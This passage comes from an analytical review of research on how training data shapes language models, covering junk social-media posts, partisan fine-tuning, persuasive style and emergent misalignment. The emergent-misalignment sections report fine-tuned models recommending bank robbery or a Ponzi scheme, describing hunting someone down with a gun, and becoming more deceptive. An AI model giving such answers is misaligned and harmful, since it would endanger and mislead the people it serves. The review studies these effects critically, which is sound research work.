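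Xing and colleagues found that the short, popular posts were angrier and more insulting than the long, ignored ones, contained more first-person pronouns, and scored higher for negative sentiment (0.175 compared with 0.058). They offer these differences as possible explanations for the decline but don't claim to have shown that any of them caused it. Because the popular posts were also the short ones, the differences could be due to length rather than popularity.

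The researchers also found that junk and control posts had similarly varied vocabularies, and inferred that the damage was more likely to come from incoherence, factual unreliability or "poor reasoning structures". If that were right, it would be close to direct evidence that bad reasoning in text leads to bad reasoning in models. But the vocabulary check rules out only repetitive wording, not tone, subject matter or the kind of account that goes viral, and they never scored the reasoning in the posts.

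### Does the result hold for other models?

Most of the headline figures come from Llama 3 8B, which was the most easily harmed of the four models. The next table gives their ARC-Challenge scores with step-by-step reasoning, after training only on control posts or only on junk.

| Model | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts | High-quality posts | Sensational or superficial posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
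| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 | 31.4 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 89.7 |

Training on short, popular posts lowered every model's score, by 7.5 points on average, and Llama's drop accounts for half of that average. Training on sensational posts lowered the scores of the two smallest models by less than a point, which could easily be chance.

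The paper summarises its results with Hedges' g, which divides the average difference between two groups by the spread of scores within them and then corrects for small samples. It reports values above 0.3 for reasoning and retrieval. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. With only four models, g is not very informative. The models' control scores in the table range from 38.1 to 90.3, so most of the spread reflects differences in their initial ability. The same drop in every model's score would produce a smaller g if the researchers had picked a more varied set of models.

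All four models got worse after training on short, popular posts. If each model were equally likely to get better or worse, this would happen about one time in 16. Three of the models belong to one family, though, so they aren't fully independent tests.

The effect persisted through several changes to the training. After one pass through the posts, the Llama copy trained on short, popular posts already scored 43.8 on direct science questions, compared with 47.1 for its control. A gap of 4.1 points remained when the researchers used a tenth of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, lost 5 points on the same questions after training on short, popular posts, but the researchers report no control for it, so some of that loss may come from further training of any kind.

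Fortune (2025) reported that junk training brought out the models' "darkest traits". That description relies heavily on Llama, whose psychopathy score on a multiple-choice personality test was 75.7 out of 100 after training on short, popular posts, 39.7 after the control posts and 2.2 before training on either. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.3 after the control posts and 1.1 after the junk posts. Llama was more agreeable after sensational posts than after high-quality ones, and about equally likely to comply with harmful requests after either.

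*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* has become more cautious since its first version, which described its findings as evidence that data quality "is a causal driver" of decline. The revision, subtitled *A Pilot Study on Twitter/X*, says that the social effects of data "could be" a causal driver and that the results may not apply to other platforms. No independent replication has turned up so far, nor have any published reviews of the conference submission.

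### Attempts to repair the damage

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama copy that had trained on short, popular posts. The most effective training method was more instruction tuning, on up to 50,000 Alpaca examples. With all 50,000, the copy still scored 17.3 points below the original model on step-by-step reasoning, compared with about 20 before the repair. Retrieval recovered much more, and the gap fell from about 23 points to 9.

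Further training on web pages or on the control posts helped less. The researchers conclude that the model has "deeply internalized" the damage, but their comparison gives a reason to doubt this. Training on the same kind of web pages lowered a healthy Llama's reasoning score from 77.2 to 66.6, so it was unlikely to bring a damaged copy back to 77.2. Training on the control posts lowered the healthy model's score to 72.1. A fairer test would give the control copy the same repair training and check whether the two copies then scored the same.

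The researchers tried to repair individual answers without more training. They gave Llama a critique of each failed answer, pointing out missing steps or errors, and asked it to try again. When Llama wrote the critiques itself, it skipped fewer steps but got even more questions wrong. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, many answers improved, and after six rounds Llama skipped steps about as often as the original model. But GPT-4o-mini's critiques also pointed out factual and logical mistakes, so some of the improvement came from the stronger model's knowledge. The damaged copy could still write out its reasoning when prompted, but the results don't show that its own reasoning was sound.

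## Do models trained on partisan communities take over their way of treating evidence?

A small language model trained on posts by Russian military bloggers responds to reports of Russian war crimes much as the bloggers do, even when researchers have suppressed its knowledge of the event. But a copy without that training imitates the bloggers' responses almost as well when told to play a Russian military blogger. Training on a community's posts can probably change how a model responds to evidence by default. It's less clear that the model learns anything it couldn't already imitate, or that the change extends to subjects the community doesn't discuss.

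### Copying a community's opinions

Researchers were training models to talk like political communities before ChatGPT existed. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small early model, on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on 4.7 million by Democrats. Each copy completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the", and a classifier scored how favourable the completions were. For 97% of the 30 people and groups in a national survey, the scores correctly predicted which party's voters liked them better. The 2026 chapter *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* still proposes the method as a way to measure partisan worldviews.

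GPT-3 Curie, a larger model with no extra training on tweets, got 93% right with its best prompt, which began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". The gap between the two models is about one item in 30. Both were predicting stances, such as liking or disliking Biden, rather than ways of arguing.

Memorisation was also a problem, because a model that repeats old tweets about Biden can't show how a community would respond to something new. With the most accurate prompt, 65% of the Republican copy's completions and 70% of the Democratic copy's already appeared in the training tweets.

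### Suppressing what a model knows about an event

Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, tried to rule out this kind of repetition. They call a community's usual way of responding to uncertain news its "epistemic stance", and a model's copying of it "epistemic stance transfer". "Stance" here means how people handle evidence, not which side they take. Someone who hears an unconfirmed report might dispute it, offer another cause, suspend judgement, demand evidence or defer to an authority.

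The researchers studied four communities: Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram, and American conservatives and liberals on Twitter. They used almost 50,000 posts from each group of bloggers, from the first three months of the 2022 invasion, and about 80,000 posts from the two American groups combined, from 2024. The test events were the massacre of civilians in Bucha and the bombing of a theatre in Mariupol for the bloggers, and the debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump for the Americans.

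The researchers matched models to a community in three ways. They fine-tuned some on posts written before the event. They gave others a system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the conversation starts, such as "You are a Russian military blogger analyzing events from a pro-Russian perspective." In the third version, they put the same instruction at the start of every question.

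The models might have learned about Bucha in pretraining, including what Russian bloggers wrote about it. To suppress this knowledge, the researchers used a method from *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025). The method relies on the way a model processes text in layers, each of which adds its results to a running list of numbers, the model's internal state. Some of these results come from attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. The rest come from the MLP, which works on each token separately.

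1. The researchers ran 100 texts about the event through the model, and 100 about related events, and recorded the internal states.
2. They subtracted the average state for the related events from the average state for the target event. The difference is a direction that stands for what is particular to Bucha, as opposed to the war in general.
3. They measured how closely each attention head's output pointed in that direction, and selected the heads with the highest scores.
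4. While the model was answering questions, they multiplied the output of those heads by a number s close to zero:

new state = old state + other heads + s × event heads + MLP

The intervention left the model's weights for everything else unchanged. Models had correctly filled in 92.3% of the blanks in sentences about Bucha before the intervention, but only 1.3% afterwards, while still answering 98% of unrelated questions correctly. On indirect questions, which described the killings and asked where they had happened, the share of correct answers fell from 87.6% to 3.2%. When asked what happened in Bucha in 2022, one model described an Austrian town with a castle.

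The researchers then gave the models short reports of each event with identifying details removed. One report, for example, said that Western media had alleged crimes by Russian troops in "a Ukrainian town". A model that had learned a general way of responding to such reports should still have resembled the bloggers, while one that only remembered their posts about Bucha should not.

The suppression may be incomplete, as Gerard and colleagues acknowledge, because it left the MLPs untouched, which earlier research describes as a model's memories. It may also remove too much. When Su and colleagues reversed the output of the heads for "San Francisco" in another model, that model listed New York City and London as cities in California. Even if the suppression removed Bucha perfectly, the model would keep what it had learned about how Russian bloggers respond to other accusations. The test therefore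 separates a way of responding from facts about one event, but not from everything the model has learned about the community.

### Measuring the difference between two sets of responses

The researchers compared models with communities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. As an invented example, suppose two communities respond to unconfirmed reports in the following proportions.

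| Response | Community P | Community Q | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute the report | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Offer another cause | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Suspend judgement | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Demand evidence | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Defer to an authority | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The divergence compares each community with the average of the two:

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

For community P, the five terms are 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.271, 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.2) = 0.175, 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = −0.132, 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) = −0.100, and 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.1) = 0. They add up to about 0.21 bits. Community Q has the same terms in a different order, so its total and the divergence are also about 0.21 bits.

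The divergence would be 0 if the communities responded identically and 1 if they had no response in common. Here, even a divergence of 0.21 is the difference between a community that mostly rejects reports and one that mostly waits for more evidence.

### What the researchers counted

The five responses in that table illustrate the theory, but the researchers counted recurring "frames" instead. Specialists read each community's posts about each event and grouped them into these frames. GPT-4 then labelled the full set of posts, and a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, labelled the replies of the models under test. Qwen's labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators on a sample of 600 replies, averaging 0.83 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

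| Community and event | Most common frame | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Russian bloggers, Bucha | Someone staged the evidence | 66.5% |
| Ukrainian bloggers, Bucha | Visible facts prove the killings | 43.1% |
| Russian bloggers, Mariupol | Ukrainian forces hid behind civilians | 28.4% |
| Ukrainian bloggers, Mariupol | Satellite images and other data prove Russian guilt | 58.4% |
| US conservatives, debate | The media rigged the debate against Trump | 47.4% |
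| US liberals, debate | Harris was composed and Trump was erratic | 68.4% |

Some of these frames describe a way of treating evidence. Declaring that a massacre was staged, before any investigation, clearly shows unearned certainty. But the claim that Harris was composed is an opinion about the debate, and blaming Ukrainian forces for civilian deaths is mostly taking sides. No frame in the study corresponds to suspending judgement. A model could therefore score well partly by adopting the community's stance.

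The frames also don't show whether an argument is distorted. A post that cites satellite images counts as evidence-based whether or not it describes them accurately, and nobody checked whether the posts or the models' replies misrepresented the other side.

### How closely the models matched

The table shows each model's divergence from the real community. The researchers suppressed knowledge of the event in every model except those in the "facts kept" column. They matched the models in the "other side" column to the opposing community and those in the last column to no community.

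| Community and event | Facts kept | Fine-tuned | System prompt | Instruction in each question | Other side | No community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bloggers, Bucha | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Ukrainian bloggers, Bucha | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Russian bloggers, Mariupol | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Ukrainian bloggers, Mariupol | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
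| US conservatives, debate | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| US liberals, debate | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 0.300 | 0.435 |

Models matched to the right community stayed close to it even without knowledge of the event, differing from it by 0.08 to 0.16. The mismatched models differed by averages of 0.300 and 0.435. Remembered facts helped a little, but they don't explain most of the resemblance.

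The highest divergences are harder to interpret, because a model not trained on a community might just have given neutral answers. Only 5% of the Russian posts about Bucha fitted neither of that community's two frames. If 78% of a model's replies fitted neither, and the rest used the two frames in the bloggers' proportions, its divergence would be 0.46, the figure in the table. The paper doesn't report how often the models used each frame, so readers can't tell whether the untrained model treated evidence differently or just declined to take a side.

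The researchers also checked whether a model responded consistently. They collected five replies to each prompt and calculated the entropy of the frames, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of replies using a given frame. The entropy is 0 bits if all five replies use the same frame, 0.72 bits if they split four to one, and 1.37 bits if they split three, one and one.

Gerard and colleagues published entropy figures for every condition only for the Ukrainian community's response to Bucha. In that case, the fine-tuned model averaged 0.654 bits and the model with a system prompt 0.686, while the model matched to the Russian side averaged 1.234 and the one matched to no community 1.567. They summarise this as below 0.7 for matched models and above 1.2 for the controls, although the version with an instruction in each question scored 0.701. Matched models were clearly more consistent, but some of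 the gap may come from the scoring, since Qwen had to sort a pro-Russian model's replies into categories designed for Ukrainian posts.

The researchers repeated the Bucha test on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and found the same pattern in all of them. However, the average divergence differs between any two models by exactly the same amount in all five conditions and for both communities, and two of the models have identical averages throughout. Repeated runs of a single model varied by 0.02 to 0.06, so separate measurements would be unlikely to be this regular. Until someone explains or replicates these figures, they add little support to the main result.

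### A one-line instruction did almost as well

A system prompt worked nearly as well as fine-tuning, which is the main problem for the claim that models learned a way of treating evidence from the posts. The average divergence was 0.127 with the system prompt and 0.107 with fine-tuning, a gap smaller than the typical variation between runs. For the US liberals, the system prompt did slightly better.

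Gerard and colleagues see this as evidence against "surface mimicry", because they expected mere imitation to fail once the facts were gone. That expectation seems wrong, since a model trained on plenty of Russian war commentary can imitate a blogger dismissing an atrocity without any information about Bucha. The system prompt works like the words "Hot take" in the earlier example of careful and careless writers.

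*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) also suggests that models have this ability before any special training. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six models in the Bucha comparison, a single direction in the model's internal state separated tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. Given one tweet from each party, this direction would rank the pair correctly about 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing it changed the text the model wrote.

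Role instructions can also affect how models handle persuasion and evidence. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), partisan personas made models more polarised about which political messages they endorsed, especially when those messages used persuasion techniques. Dash, Reymond and colleagues report in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* that models given a persona tend to reason towards conclusions that suit it. A model playing a partisan may also exaggerate what real partisans think.

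Fine-tuning still seems to have changed the models' default behaviour, which a prompt can't do. The fine-tuned models' divergence averaged 0.107, compared with 0.435 for models matched to no community. In one published example, a model fine-tuned on Russian posts responded to a one-sentence report about Bucha by calling the coverage "a carefully orchestrated information provocation" and adding that much of the footage could be staged.

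The training posts and the test concerned the same war or the same election campaign, so the results can't show that habits of argument transfer to other subjects. The researchers plan to test medicine, law and science. They say that models kept their community's way of reasoning on events other than the suppressed one, but they give no figures.

Reversing the accusation would help distinguish a way of treating evidence from a stance. Researchers could show the pro-Russian model an equally uncertain report of crimes by Ukrainian troops. If the model had learned to reject unconfirmed reports in general, it should call this one staged too. If it accepted the report without question, it would have learned to dismiss evidence that embarrasses Russia. That would still be a bad habit of argument, but it would be tied to one side and might not affect how the model evaluates a tax study.

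### Does partisan text affect judgements of truth?

In an older experiment without role instructions, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from Reddit or news sites (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*). On a political questionnaire, left-wing text generally moved the models' answers left and right-wing text moved them right. Most shifts were small, but the largest moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

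A shift in a model's political answers could be just a side effect of fine-tuning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that even training on sports loyalties changed models' political answers, though in no consistent partisan direction. A side effect is a less likely explanation for the shifts that Feng and colleagues found, because those mostly followed the politics of the training text.

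They then trained copies of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, using the same labelled political claims for each copy. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the copies performed differently depending on the partisan leaning of the source. This tests the treatment of evidence more directly than a questionnaire does, because the copies had to judge whether claims were true and differed only in their partisan training text. It still doesn't test argument directly, since a detector outputs a label without giving reasons. A detector could also have learned which side's claims resemble its training text without learning a general way of weighing evidence.

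### Fine-tuning on political Reddit comments

Training on hostile political comments can make a model's writing more convincing without revealing much about its reasoning. Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a Meta model from 2023, on pairs of comments and replies from about 1,500 popular posts in each of 16 Reddit forums. The forums included r/Republican, r/IncelTears, r/conspiracy and r/JoeRogan, so the model learned from communities that disagree with one another. It could have picked up what heated Reddit replies have in common, but we can't tell from this design whether it adopted any one community's way of treating evidence.

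The researchers compared the original and fine-tuned models on 48 new comments, with and without a prompt that named the forum and asked for an engaging, natural reply. Fine-tuning increased the overlap between the model's wording and the real replies. It also lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 38.7 to 30.2. Next-token training is designed to lower perplexity, regardless of the quality of the arguments.

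Sixteen people then rated replies to ten of the comments for credibility, from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. Credibility here meant how human a reply seemed, so a fallacious reply could score 5. The fine-tuned model with a prompt scored 3.87, and the human replies scored 3.71. With so few raters and comments, the difference of 0.16 could easily be due to chance.

The original model with a prompt was the most provocative, at 4.03. As with the military bloggers, a short instruction was enough to bring out behaviour that might otherwise look like a result of training.

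Pazzaglia and colleagues also write that the fine-tuned model became more extreme when it replied to polarised discussions, and sometimes made definite claims in response to ambiguous comments. These observations come closest to distorted argument, but the researchers don't report how often this happened or how the original model compared. Repeating the experiment to find out would be hard, because they describe the training in two incompatible ways, as three passes through the data on one processor and as two passes on eight.

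## Which features of persuasive writing change a model, and does the change spread?

One experiment found that confident, moralising or emotional text does more than hedged or neutral text to keep a small language model on one side of an issue, but it measured only the model's stance, not how the model argued. Training on narrow, harmful examples can also change what a model does on unrelated subjects, but other models wrote nearly all of the examples known to do this. Human writing has had this effect only under limited conditions.

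### Ten features, one at a time

Persuasive text usually combines many features, so it is hard to tell which ones affect a model. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tried to separate ten of them. They built 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, on topics from slaughterhouse audits to pets. The passages in each pair share a topic and are supposed to differ in only one feature. For example, in a pair that varies certainty, sensors have "conclusively confirmed" an animal's presence in a ventilation shaft in one passage, while preliminary data suggests its "possible presence" in the other.

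The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on each set of 100 passages. One copy of each model trained on the confident passages, another on the tentative ones, and so on through the ten features. They repeated every run with five random seeds to vary the chance elements of training.

Each copy then took a test of 50 questions about animal welfare, each with two prewritten answers. One answer favours the animals, and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion, for instance because it accepts a trade-off. The two answers share almost all their vocabulary about animal welfare, so a copy shouldn't prefer one just because its training made words like "suffering" more familiar.

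The copies didn't write anything. The researchers calculated how probable each copy made the two answers:

preference score = average ln(p) per token of the pro-animal answer − average ln(p) per token of the other answer

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token. For example, if every token of the pro-animal answer had a probability of 0.4 and every token of the other answer had 0.2, the score would be ln(0.4) − ln(0.2), or about 0.69. A score of 0 means no preference.

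The effect of a feature is the average score after training on passages that have it, minus the average score after training on passages that lack it.

| Feature | Effect on Llama 3.2 1B | Effect on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
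| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

An effect of 0.192 makes each token of the pro-animal answer about 21% more probable relative to the other answer. Most effects were weaker on Mistral, where the effects of certainty, emotion words and evaluative claims could easily be due to chance. All five seeds used the same passages and questions, so the results might differ with another 100 passages.

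Brazilek and Dunn first tried to trace the influence of single passages. The largest effects they found changed sign between versions of the dataset, which suggests that influence tracing may be too noisy to detect small differences in how people write.

### Did the models learn a position or a tone?

Before any fine-tuning, each model scored the pro-animal answer higher on 48 of the 50 questions, and Llama's average preference score was 0.774. Most of the Llama copies scored lower after fine-tuning. The score fell to 0.688 after the confident passages and to 0.496 after the tentative ones, so the largest effect in the table comes from confident text weakening the model's pro-animal stance less than tentative text did.

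Some passages strengthened Llama's stance. Its score rose to 0.891 after passages with moral vocabulary, 0.863 after evaluative claims and 0.829 after descriptions of severe harm. Mistral started lower, at 0.594, and most of its copies stayed near or slightly above that score.

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position when the text asserts one, but learns only about the scene when the text just describes it. This fits the moral vocabulary results, because calling a rescue a "moral duty" asserts a position. It fits the certainty results less well, because the confident passage about the ventilation shaft asserts that an animal is in there, which is not a position on how people should treat animals.

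The wording of the test answers may explain the certainty result. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-animal answers tend to be plainer statements, while the alternatives contain more concessions. A copy trained on flat assertions could give flat assertions a higher probability regardless of their content. It would then have carried certainty from sensors over to ethics, and learned something closer to a habit of argument than to a stance. Researchers could check this by rewriting the test so that the pro-animal answers make the concessions.

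Confidence can't be the whole explanation either. The certainty and hedging pairs vary nearly the same thing in opposite directions, yet hedging affected Mistral about seven times as much as certainty did. The two sets of passages must differ in some other way. Several pairs differ in their facts as well as their style. In one, the trapped animal is bleeding from deep cuts in the first passage and resting calmly in the second.

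Whichever explanation is right, choosing between two prewritten answers measures a model's stance and shows nothing about how fairly it argues.

Brazilek and Dunn advise people who write about animal welfare to say "the animals suffer" rather than "the animals may suffer" if their text may end up in training data. Where the evidence supports only the weaker claim, following this advice would add overconfident claims to the training data.

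### Training on valid arguments

If models can learn a bad way of arguing from one subject and apply it to another, they should be able to do the same with a good one. Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020), in *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, tested this with GPT-2, which is now mainly of historical interest. They generated texts from 71 valid forms of argument, on subjects such as family relations, football fans and shampoo. Some copies of the model saw only three of these forms:

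- Every F is a G, and this is an F, so this is a G.
- Every F is a G, so anything that is not a G is not an F.
- Every F is a G, and every G is an H, so every F is an H.

The researchers mixed the arguments with an equal number of extracts from news stories and books. They then asked the models to complete the conclusions of new arguments, adding "not" where it belonged. The table shows the largest model's results, averaged over several training sets.

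| Test | Correct conclusion | Opposite conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7% | 1.5% |
| Trained forms, familiar subjects | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained forms, new subjects | 76.2% | 3.2% |
| New forms, familiar subjects | 60.3% | 16.9% |
| New forms, new subjects | 45.8% | 22.1% |

Practice with arguments about football fans improved the model's arguments about the new subjects, which were dinosaurs and philosophers. The improvement was less consistent on new forms of argument. When these arguments were also about new subjects, the model reached the opposite conclusion about half as often as the correct one.

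The effect of training also depended on the model's size. Betz and colleagues wrote an unfinished argument by hand: every philosopher is mortal, Hermes is not mortal, therefore Hermes… The largest model completed it with the conclusion that Hermes is not a philosopher in 2 of 100 attempts before training on the three forms and in all 100 afterward. The smallest model reached that conclusion twice after the same training.

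Training on valid arguments also raised scores by up to 17 percentage points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It made no difference on LogiQA, a set of critical-thinking questions from China's civil service exam, or on a task of finding the unstated premise in an everyday argument. These last two tasks are closer to spotting an overgeneralisation or a straw man, which can't be done from the form of the argument alone.

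Betz and colleagues thought it unsurprising that models pick up reasoning flaws from text full of fallacies. Their experiment didn't test this, because they didn't train a model on invalid arguments.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Most of the evidence on whether the effects of bad training spread comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and the model began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

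Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. When a user needed money quickly, a copy of the model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers didn't become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

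The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal state into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text.

1. They compared how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after the bad training, using the same test prompts.
2. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
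3. They added each of these to the internal state of the original GPT-4o, to see whether it started giving malicious answers, and subtracted the strongest ones from misaligned copies, to see whether they stopped.
4. They looked up the texts that activated the ten features with the strongest effects.

One of the ten, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, and one to scathing reviews. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad training. Strengthening random features almost never had this effect.

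Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including some who would give bad advice. Training on bad advice then makes such a character more prominent, because that lowers the loss, and the model takes on the character's other behaviour too. This resembles the invented example of careful and careless writers.

Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. There might also be a feature for careless arguers, but they weren't looking for one.

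### Human-written text rarely has this effect

In these experiments, models wrote the bad advice and the insecure code. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mistakes people had made: wrong answers to maths problems, flawed questions and answers on many subjects, and real code with security holes. The fine-tuned copies that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, whichever dataset they were trained on.

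Copies that had become less coherent also gave some misaligned answers, but this was probably a different effect. Good human-written data caused nearly as much misalignment in these copies as bad data, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. The answers were also milder. For example, a copy trained on ordinary Python code recommended politely asking a neighbour to keep off the lawn, then putting up a sign, and finally urinating on the grass "to assert dominance".

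The other exception was a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Training it on human-written data, even harmless data, as much as tripled that rate. Most of the additional misaligned answers were of the same kinds as before.

Wang and colleagues don't rule out that more obviously malicious human writing could cause emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues looked for such writing by searching a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on requests and responses that a model made from the same content did. The question-and-answer format, or the way models write, seems to matter more than the subject.

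Forum posts are much more like those web documents than the requests and responses. If distorted argument spreads in the same way, fine-tuning a model on a few thousand badly argued, model-written answers could do more harm than using a similar number of angry forum posts about diet.

The experiments only gave small amounts of text to models that were already assistants, so they don't show that human writing is harmless in pretraining. If Wang and colleagues are right, the model learns its bad characters in pretraining.

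### How far does the change spread?

Training a model on bad diet advice would probably affect its answers about exercise more than its answers about business tax. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether bad training has more effect on prompts that are closer to the training questions. They used 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Before training, they measured how far the model's internal state for each prompt was from its average state for the training questions. Afterwards, the answers tended to be more malicious for prompts that had been closer. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data.

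That figure probably overstates how predictable any single answer is, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. With three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a malicious answer.

The format of the training examples mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. On average, such changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half.

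Li and colleagues argue that this is ordinary generalisation, not a switch to an evil persona. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, its malice was unrelated to distance. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) objects similarly that a change in a model's internal features results from the training and doesn't explain why its effect spreads. It hypothesises that metaphors in the training data help carry the effect from one subject to another, because they connect subjects in ordinary language.

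The two explanations are more similar than they sound. Wang and colleagues found that different kinds of bad training activated different mixtures of persona features, and some of those features could be more active on prompts that resemble the training data. Under either explanation, a test on business tax alone could miss a habit that had spread from diet to exercise.

### Stopping the training early

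Developers can often avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 openly available models on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued this one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

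Only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion weights. The researchers tested copies saved during training and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In 5 of the 7 affected runs, they could stop training early enough to avoid misalignment and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They counted a copy as safe if it showed no statistically significant harm, so small effects may have remained.

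Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that dangerous medical advice is already close to what the test measures. The same problem would arise with distorted argument. A model trained on caricatures of doctors can't learn the task without learning to caricature someone, but early stopping might still keep it from caricaturing economists too.

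Small amounts of good data can also undo the effect. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o with 200 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But 50,000 instruction examples didn't fully restore the Llama copy trained on short, popular tweets, so the two kinds of damage may be quite different.

Dishonesty seems to spread more readily than malice. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested their models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Training on insecure code significantly lowered the score in 13 runs, whereas 7 runs became misaligned on the sentence completions. Stopping training early avoided the drop in TruthfulQA score in 11 of the 13 runs.

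Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately across eight models and 13 training sets. After training on one set of bad maths answers, the models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but their deception scores rose. An experiment that finds no misaligned answers could therefore still miss a change in how honestly a model argues. None of the eight behaviours was a form of distorted argument, though deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) come fairly close.

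Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how easily it became misaligned. The two newest models changed least overall. One of them, Qwen3.8 27B, may have changed less because the fine-tuning method didn't adjust most of the parts that pass information between tokens.

### When the model only becomes less coherent

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its answers on an unrelated one. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, one copy of Qwen2.5 32B learned to name favourite teams from coastal American states and another to name teams from the South, each from fewer than 100 examples. The coastal copy was expected to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative, but their answers to nine political questions changed in similar ways. Both became more favourable to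 gun rights, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one.

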